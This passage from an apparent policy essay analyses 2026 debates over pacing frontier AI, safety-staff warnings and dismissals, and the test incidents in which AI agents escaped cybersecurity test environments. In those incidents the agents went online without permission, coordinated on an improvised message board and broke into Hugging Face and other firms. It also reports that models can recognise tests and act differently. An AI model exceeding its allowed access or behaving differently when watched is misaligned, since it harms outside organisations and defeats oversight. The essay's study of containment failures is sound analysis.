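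In the essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab should let external evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and asked governments to require it of its rivals. Second, labs in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and a pact to delay new products could look like a cartel. Third, democratic governments should seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as possible.

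Amodei was asking for more than he expected to get. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that he called the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Someone who thinks governments are that slow does not believe they could step in quickly if an AI system went wrong. Amodei's appeals to governments are therefore only weak evidence that he overrates them.

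Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). He also told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its development (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Musk, the founder of xAI, replied only "Dario is right" and promised nothing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

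When lab leaders say they cannot slow down alone, they could mean several things. If they mean that a lab cannot halt its own work, they are wrong, as OpenAI and Anthropic both showed in 2026. Anthropic has made a more defensible argument, that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Lab leaders may also mean that stopping would be too expensive, in which case the obstacle is incentives. Executives seldom say which they mean, and an audience could easily think they mean that a lab cannot halt its own work.

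Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The comparison could lead readers to overrate METR, which has no such backing. Karpf also doubts that the AI industry can restrain itself, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

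### What officials answered

On 4 September, about five weeks after lab employees appealed to Washington, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework. Their letter described coordinated efforts of this kind as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe" (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Here two groups each asked the other to act, which is the closest example in the public record of each side thinking someone else can stop frontier AI. The lawmakers may have overestimated the labs' freedom to make such an agreement, because the labs were worried about competition law. But the lawmakers seem to have judged their own powers accurately, since they had written the laws and were saying that more was needed. Both groups were also campaigning, not simply waiting for the other to act.

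Bessent gave the federal government's answer two days after Pachocki's essay. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. Bessent was predicting what China would do and judging how a pause would hurt America, so his statement does not show that he mistakenly believed anyone had the power to stop AI.

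His "can't" is an exaggeration, though, because the administration had already held back some AI models that summer. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases are evidence that Washington can delay a release, but export controls are not a general power to stop dangerous AI, and a lab can keep training a model that it isn't allowed to sell.

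People also disagree about whether a short pause would let China overtake America. Anthropic has argued that America and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing export controls and stopping Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones. With a lead that long, they could slow down for several months and still be ahead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research first, partly to show China that America is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. He thinks an American pause might change China's behaviour, which Bessent treats as fixed.

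China's reaction gave Bessent some support. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposals a "Cold War tactic". Chinese officials may have suspected the American labs of trying to preserve their lead. That would be understandable, because Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping export controls on it. The two governments have since agreed on a smaller measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would give each government information sooner, but no authority over the other's labs.

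President Trump, unlike the others, claimed to be in control. He rejected pacing as a gift to China, and on 14 September he called the concern behind it a "sick conspiracy". According to Grech, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Taken literally, this overstates a president's legal powers over AI development, but it may have been only a boast. A president who thinks the danger is invented has no reason to use whatever power he has. Three days after Trump's comments, Grech noted that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position they had just endorsed.

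Trump's tone softened later in the autumn. He signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies on 29 September. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, "Trump says AI risks can be managed..."). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, "Trump warns against robust regulations..."). Lab leaders still appealing to Washington by then could not have been confident that it would act. The legislation Amodei proposed at the end of that month includes a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

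### Asking for rules and lobbying against them

Critics doubt that the companies want to be regulated. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If Bores is right, executives know who could be given power over them and are trying to prevent it. Incentives would then explain their conduct, rather than a false belief about who can stop AI.

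The companies' record on SB 1047, the California bill that would have let the state seek a court order against a dangerous model, partly supports this reading. OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that "we are not certain of this". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes Anthropic's response as stalling.

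OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying it is working on safeguards that governments have not yet required, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios. This does not answer the point about audits, because a company can withdraw its own policy, unlike a law. Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has long supported well-considered regulation, even when critics accused it of seeking rules that would favour itself.

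A company can oppose a particular bill and still want regulation, since the bill may be badly written or a state may be the wrong body to enforce it. If a company resisted every binding proposal that came close to passing, that would be stronger evidence that it doesn't want regulation. OpenAI's resistance to audits in several states looks worse than Anthropic's hesitant support for one bill.

The people who make the public appeals may also have little to do with the lobbying. Pachocki could sincerely want a slower race while colleagues in another department tried to defeat an audit bill. Someone at OpenAI who heard Altman talk about the need to slow down, but didn't know about the lobbying in Massachusetts, could easily be misled into thinking that mandatory audits were coming with the company's support.

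## Accounts from staff who warned, resigned or were dismissed

Most employees who have publicly described warning a frontier lab took their concern to someone with the power to act on it, who listened but carried on. This may mean that managers had other priorities or judged the danger differently, but it isn't evidence that anyone was wrong about who was in control. Other accounts describe fear of retaliation, or a race that no company can stop alone. The Microsoft case is the only one below in which a company sent a worried employee to somebody else.

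### The departures of 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and, as Fortune (2025) recounts, that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time". Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who resigned the same month, suggested that OpenAI was sowing divisions within the company, according to Fortune (2024). Such divisions would make it harder for staff to learn how many colleagues shared their worries.

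OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at the company was forecasting AI progress, left in April 2024 without signing. According to AIWI, he risked losing shares worth about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After reporters published the terms in May, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's shares and began releasing former employees from the agreement. Altman said he had not known about the threat.

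In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns and to support an anonymous way of reporting them, the New York Post (2024) reported. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests they feared the consequences.

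The signatories argued that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

### Warnings that managers overruled

In 2026, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The New York Times saw the emails and reported that, according to the employees, OpenAI introduced no further security measures (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, carried by Business Standard, 2026).

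The two employees were right to think the executives could act. The executives had the authority and several months to use it, and they knew about the problem from the emails. They cited the release date in their reply, so the incentives explanation fits best. They may also have thought the existing precautions were good enough, though they didn't give that as their reason. If they were relying on the test environment to contain the models, they overrated a safeguard, as some people on Piper Alpha did.

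*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times's report, includes OpenAI's reply. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve faster. Employees also told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman is not deeply involved. Because Altman is the chief executive, a new recruit or an outside official could easily overestimate how much he knows about such matters.

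Other OpenAI staff had complained about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and some took their complaints to the board. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, draws on interviews with five people familiar with the complaints. Staff had argued that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. For example, anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own job. Some of those who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

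OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the main one does not contain its models' weights. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work in August 2026, so OpenAI was evidently able to do more once its leaders decided to.

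Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". DePue added that they value speed more than security, so this "can't" means "won't". The AI critic Gary Marcus, who distinguished the two more carefully, thinks OpenAI's board has the power to act but doubts that it will. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI should replace its management and that the board should be liable if it did nothing.

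In November Axios drew on more than 20 interviews to describe a wider dispute at OpenAI and Anthropic. NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarises it as a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives over how fast AI should develop and whether people can be sure of controlling it. Some experts thought AI was already near a critical threshold and wanted to pause the training of new models. Others thought people could keep control even if AI's abilities grew sharply. Staff also accused managers of putting the race ahead of safety.

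Here too, the researchers appealed to the people who could stop. Amodei said rapid development and safety do not necessarily conflict, and that Anthropic would not speed up training or release until it was confident enough in its models' safety. Six days after Axios published its report, he disclosed the delay to Anthropic's next training run. It isn't clear whether pressure from staff contributed, but the delay shows that managers could do at least part of what the worried researchers wanted.

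The researchers said they were concerned partly because models can now often recognise a test and change their behaviour, so a system may look safe in testing and act differently elsewhere. A board member or official who trusts the lab to know whether its model is dangerous may therefore be assuming the lab has information it lacks.

### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 September 2026 he announced his resignation from Anthropic in a social media post, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, which implies that either company could act responsibly.

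*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon gave a different explanation for each company. He thought staff at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

The belief that Coxon attributes to Anthropic's staff is almost the opposite of a belief gap. Trusting someone else to stop a dangerous system would give them a reason to relax. In Coxon's account they trust nobody else, which gives them a reason to keep building in the hope that the most careful company will get there first, though they may be wrong about how careful they are.

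Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with parts of the post and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The second reason is a version of the belief that stopping alone would achieve nothing or make matters worse.

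Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This seems to contradict Axios's report that researchers are worried and executives are more confident. Marks may have meant senior researchers, or executives may worry more than their staff but still want to continue because they fear losing the race. If Marks is right, managers' ignorance of the technology's dangers does not explain Anthropic's decisions.

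Five days after the resignation, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, which was the closest Anthropic came to a public reply. In effect, he accepted much of the warning but wanted other labs and governments to act as well.

Hubinger still had the same job title in late November, when NV reported on the dispute. So it is possible to say alarming things about Anthropic in public and keep working there, at least for a team leader with a reputation outside the company. A junior employee might be less safe. Staying also lets a critic keep some influence over decisions and see how the next model behaves. Coxon gave up both by leaving.

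### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, the external evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

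The former employees disagree. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished doing so.

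*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a four-page letter that all three dismissed employees published on 8 October. They denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also urged the company to preserve that ability and keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the organisation. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or restricting its access.

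OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it has not disclosed the specific violations.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could frighten other staff, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure they won't do the same. According to the letter, the company's communications about the case were making current employees "afraid to speak". This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in dispute with OpenAI, but it fits the fear explanation better than the others.

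An earlier dismissal left staff with the same uncertainty. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". In the week of the Journal's report, a researcher resigned from OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT because she feared they could be used to manipulate people. Both knew that OpenAI's leaders were responsible for the product and commercial decisions they opposed.

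METR depends on OpenAI's employees for much of what it learns about an incident. If fear makes them more guarded, METR will learn less, but officials and the public may still assume that an independent auditor knows everything important. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

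### Patterns in AIWI's collection

AIWI has compiled 22 cases of people who raised concerns inside AI and technology companies. Six involve named whistleblowers. Besides Kokotajlo, they include Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after executives blocked a paper on the risks of AI. The other 16 became public through people who spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026.

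All six named people raised the matter internally with the people in charge before turning to outsiders. Jack Poulson, for instance, spent about a month asking Google to explain a censored search engine it was building for China, then resigned and campaigned against it. None of the six assumed that an outside body was already dealing with the problem.

Shane Jones's case comes closest to one party passing responsibility for a danger to another. Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. The product used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Jones told CNBC in March 2024 that Microsoft acknowledged the problem but would not withdraw the product and referred him to OpenAI, which did not reply. He then wrote to US senators and to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. Microsoft said it was committed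 to addressing employees' concerns in line with its policies. It later updated some safety features, according to AIWI, but never took the product off the market.

Microsoft deployed the product and could have switched it off without asking anyone. OpenAI could have changed the model, so Microsoft was not necessarily mistaken about OpenAI's powers when it referred Jones there. Microsoft may just have wanted to keep the product available. But a less persistent employee might have accepted the referral and assumed that OpenAI was handling the matter, although nobody there had answered.

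In the anonymous cases, AIWI found that internal channels for the concern did not exist, were inadequate, or were part of the complaint. Six of these cases involve OpenAI and five involve Elon Musk's xAI. Insiders reported that in 2025 OpenAI cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and tested earlier versions than the ones it released. A deployer or official who read those test results could easily think they described the released product. According to AIWI, xAI had only two or three people working on safety for most of that year.

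AIWI observes that anonymous accounts now far outnumber named ones. If people are more willing to speak anonymously, that supports the fear explanation, but the count might also have risen because journalists were paying more attention to AI. Anonymity also offers less protection than it used to. In one of the 16 cases, OpenAI's security team gave a version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen information that had leaked to the press.

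Whistleblowing has hurt even some people who won their cases. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but is still unemployed. Only one of the six named whistleblowers still works for the company they complained about. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side, so its collection is better evidence of what insiders experienced than of why managers acted as they did.

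### Staff pressure over a political donation

OpenAI's staff have sometimes had more influence than the company's formal rules give them. In 2025 Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates favourable to the AI industry. The fund said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Employees criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said the donation was personal.

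*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), written for the news site Semafor, uses internal Slack messages to describe the dispute. On 1 June 2026 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a blog post about the company's political position. In the published version, OpenAI stated that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after publication, Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that he felt terrible that the fund had become such a distraction for them and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time".

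Any OpenAI employee who assumed that complaining to Brockman, the company's president, was pointless underestimated what staff could do together, even after a staff letter had helped bring Altman back in November 2023. The episode doesn't show how many employees made this mistake, because nobody seems to have asked them beforehand whether they expected Brockman to back down, though those who complained presumably thought it might work.

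Staff pressure may not have been the only reason Brockman changed his mind about the donation. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fund had expected the money by the end of March, so it was already more than two months late. Brockman's decision also saved him $25 million, whereas cancelling a model could cost OpenAI far more. The fund could manage without his money because the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had given it $50 million. In July a group of OpenAI employees said they would put more than $200,000 into a rival fund, the Guardrails Alliance, which attributed Brockman's reversal to pressure from inside and outside the company.

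Staff say Brockman is also one of the two executives who make many of OpenAI's daily security decisions. Two employees privately asked executives for better monitoring, without success. Open criticism from many colleagues, however, seems to have changed Brockman's mind about a donation. The cases differ because monitoring would have delayed a product, but employees who have failed on their own might have more success if colleagues joined them.

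### The people who leave no record

People who speak out are unusual in being willing to risk a job or a large sum of money, and they often have savings or a reputation that makes it easier to find another job. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted in 2024 that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after. Some of that majority may have thought the dangers were small, while others may have been worried but kept quiet.

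AIWI's collection is selective too. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases before choosing 22, and reports that all six named cases led to some change at the company. Someone who complained, achieved nothing and went back to work would be much less likely to appear in the collection. Before May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also kept some former employees from describing what they had seen.

These accounts are especially unlikely to reveal a belief gap, because an employee who thinks the board or a regulator will stop a dangerous model has no reason to resign or call a journalist. Suppose 100 people notice the same danger. Forty stay quiet because they wrongly believe the board will step in, 30 because they are afraid and 20 because they think nothing will help. The other ten complain. A study of only those ten would not find the false belief about the board, even though it was the most common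 reason for silence.

Staff who speak out provide some evidence about the silent majority when they describe their colleagues. Coxon described people who had not taken in the danger or were caught in a race, and Marks described commercial pressure and fear of rivals. Neither explanation involves staff waiting for a regulator or board to step in. But Coxon and Marks may not know what their colleagues privately believe, and someone who has just resigned in protest has some reason to portray those who stayed as complacent.

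Hindsight may distort these accounts, as it may have distorted the accident witnesses' testimony. The emails that The New York Times saw are more reliable than memories in this respect, because the two employees and the executives wrote them before anyone knew about the break-in. A manager may also have rejected a warning for reasons the employee never heard. Companies are often unwilling to discuss individual employees in public, so the former employee's version can go largely unanswered.

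To learn about the people who kept quiet, a researcher could start from a problem that many employees could have noticed. OpenAI's main code repository would be suitable, because everyone with access could see how much it revealed. The researcher could interview some of those who complained about it and a random sample of those who did not, and ask both groups who they had expected to fix it. If the silent group often named a particular executive or the board, the researcher could then find out whether that executive or the board knew about the problem and could have fixed it.

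## The 2026 test incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Between January and July 2026, AI models that several companies were testing for hacking ability reached the computer systems of outside organisations, which nobody had intended. The developers found out days, weeks or, in one case, about seven months later. They have since published many of the dates on which staff noticed something, told someone or stopped a test. These dates are some of the most direct evidence of who relied on whom in the AI industry.

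Anthropic's case is the strongest sign of a belief gap. The company relied on an outside testing company, Irregular, to keep its test machines offline, but they were online. OpenAI's case looks different. Several groups of staff each saw part of the problem, but nobody put the parts together, and the people who investigated it underestimated the danger.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July, the main dates given in the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

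| Date | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | Saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | On-call staff | Traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Found that agents had compromised an internal system, took it offline and repaired it |
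| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced that it had suffered a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Began investigating a new alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI's security staff | Linked their own agents to the break-in and stopped the tests |

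Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the day OpenAI stopped the tests. The company was running them on its own systems, so it always had the authority and the technical means to stop them. It also had most of the information it needed, but that information was split among different people. The staff who responded on 27 June knew agents were using an improvised message board. A week later, the leaders handling the compromised system did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered. They had the system repaired, and the tests resumed the next day.

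The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The staff may have thought the repairs in early July had solved the problem.

Hugging Face had traces of an attacker but did not know who it was. It could defend its own systems, but it could not ask OpenAI to stop the tests because it did not know OpenAI was responsible. When the two companies compared their findings on 20 July, they found they had been investigating some of the same stolen credentials.

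### Reliance or misjudgement?

The on-call staff in June looked at the activity, misjudged the risk and concluded that the test could continue. They do not seem to have been waiting for someone else to act. The risk was easy to misjudge because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. The staff may also have trusted the barriers around the test to hold, which would be a false belief about equipment, like the belief that Piper Alpha's sprinklers worked.

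A belief gap is more plausible for the team that saw the activity in May. They could have assumed that security staff already knew, or that someone responsible for the tests would deal with it. But they could also have reported it and got no response, or thought it was harmless. OpenAI's report doesn't say whom they told.

The leaders who dealt with the compromised system in July may have overestimated how much information reached them. If they assumed staff would have reported anything important, they made the same mistake as senior NASA officials before the *Challenger* launch, though there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI deliberately withheld information.

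Normalisation of deviance fits less well. A different group seems to have dealt with each warning sign, so nobody had much chance to get used to them.

Incentives probably mattered too. Information was lacking partly because executives had earlier put the release schedule ahead of two employees' warnings about monitoring. A tight schedule might also explain why the tests restarted one day after the repairs, though OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or why.

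OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an earlier alert might not have been enough. Staff had already investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests continued after the first and resumed after the second. An alert can lead to a halt only if whoever receives it understands the danger and knows they are allowed to stop the test. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who makes that decision.

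Even after OpenAI decided to stop, its staff overestimated how much they had switched off. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models most involved in the break-in, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had missed. An executive who read the first report would have been wrong for up to six days about a system on the company's own machines.

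### Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular

Irregular builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI labs. Anthropic's tests with Irregular were meant to run offline, but the machines were connected to the internet. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and said neither company knew about the connection.

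Anthropic discovered its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted it to check its own records. On Thursday 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, saw signs that models had been online, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On Monday it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

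In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. It then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. This is unusually good evidence of what its staff believed, because they wrote it before anything went wrong, when they had no reason to protect themselves, whereas the witnesses in the accident inquiries described their beliefs afterwards. Someone may have copied the sentence from an earlier test without thinking about it, but even then nobody at Anthropic seems to have doubted it.

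Irregular could have stopped the tests by disconnecting the machines, and Anthropic could have stopped them by withdrawing its models, as it did within a day of starting its review. Both had months to act but lacked the information they needed. Anthropic wrongly assumed that Irregular knew the state of its own machines, so Anthropic had a belief gap about Irregular's information but not about Irregular's authority or technical means.

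It is less clear what Irregular's staff believed. They might have thought that Anthropic wanted the machines online, or that Anthropic was restricting the connection itself. If so, each company was relying on the other, as the claim about AI predicts. But Anthropic calls the problem a "misconfiguration", which suggests that someone at Irregular may have set up the machines incorrectly. If so, only Anthropic was relying on a control that did not exist.

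Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connections before the tests, monitoring them live or reading the records more carefully. Reading records at random would have been slow. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so someone reading 100 random records a day would have needed about eight months, on average, to find one of the six. Checking whether the machines could reach the internet should have been much quicker. If nobody made such a simple check, each company may have thought the other had done it, or it may not have occurred to either of them.

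eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic now requires outside testers to verify, before every test, that the machines are isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a process for making sure that a test environment is sealed where it should be. The new rules suggest that this duty had been unclear or unassigned.

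The belief that the machines were offline also made it seem safe to remove other protections, which looks like what Sagan calls overcompensation. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it puts on its released models, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained, and says the missing safeguards would have blocked what the models did.

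Anthropic says it is fixing the problems "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible response to the problem of many hands, because Anthropic can make repairs without first settling how much of the blame is Irregular's. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it later concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their targets were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline.

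### Four labs and one tester

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta relied on Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Google later confirmed that its models had also been involved.

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it attributed the internet access to a "misconfiguration by Irregular". News reports named the model, Muse Spark 1.1, but not the company it hacked. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective, and The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* noted that details were still scarce.

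In its statement, Meta blames Irregular alone for the mistake, whereas Anthropic describes a misunderstanding on both sides. If Meta had relied entirely on Irregular to isolate the machines, it had the same belief gap as Anthropic. But a company has an obvious reason to blame its contractor, and Meta doesn't mention what it had checked itself.

Google's models broke into three companies in May, also during tests by Irregular. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, quotes a press report that Google learned of this in July but did not disclose it until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google explained that its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

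| Lab | Earliest known case with Irregular | When the lab knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January | 24 July, and August for the January case | 30 July for the first three cases |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |
| Google | May | July | 18 September |

Google's delay was a choice, not a mistake about who was in control. But an official who had read the other three labs' disclosures in August could reasonably have thought, wrongly, that Google had nothing to report.

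All four labs depended on Irregular to isolate the machines, so they were not four independent checks, even though they compete with one another and have separate safety teams. Ticong (2026), in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, reports that Irregular linked Meta's case to the same problem as the earlier ones. Sagan calls this kind of shared failure a common-mode error. A lab may even have assumed that Irregular's machines were secure because its rivals used them, though no lab has said so.

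The power to stop the tests was also divided, since Anthropic could halt only its own and only Irregular could disconnect the machines for every client. Anthropic stopped testing on Thursday 23 July but did not tell Irregular until the following Monday, and Irregular told OpenAI that Wednesday. Irregular therefore did not know there was a problem over the weekend, and none of the published accounts covers whether other labs were still running tests on those machines then.

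Irregular has said little about its own part. It told Axios that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" and was still investigating (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). It later emphasised to Semafor that the incidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action", and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had resolved the issues and was developing new standards for safe testing. It would be more useful to know what Irregular's staff thought the labs had asked for, because that could show whether Irregular and the labs were relying on each other.

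### A test that was online on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, but without any such misunderstanding. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to test them under realistic conditions. The test began on 25 July, and three days later the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers. It stopped the test and isolated the machines within about an hour, according to OpenAI's account (2026).

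The institute both ran and monitored the test, so it was clearly responsible for intervening. Staff who know that a machine is online also have more reason to watch what it sends out. Either fact could explain why the institute noticed within three days a problem that Anthropic and Irregular had missed for months. But the agents in the institute's test may also have been easier to catch because they were sending out unusual amounts of data.

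The institute removed some safeguards even though it knew its machines were online, which weakens the suggestion that Anthropic removed its own only because it thought the machines were offline. The institute's mistake was about the agents. It had authorised them to attack only a simulated network but had not told them explicitly what they could do on the open internet, and it later named this as a possible cause.

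The institute stopped the test and six days later, on 3 August, told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had been involved. OpenAI could presumably have cut off the institute's access to the model at any time, but until then it didn't know it had a reason to. Outside testers may be the only people who can see what a model is doing, so a lab that is able to halt its own model may not know that it needs to.

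### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

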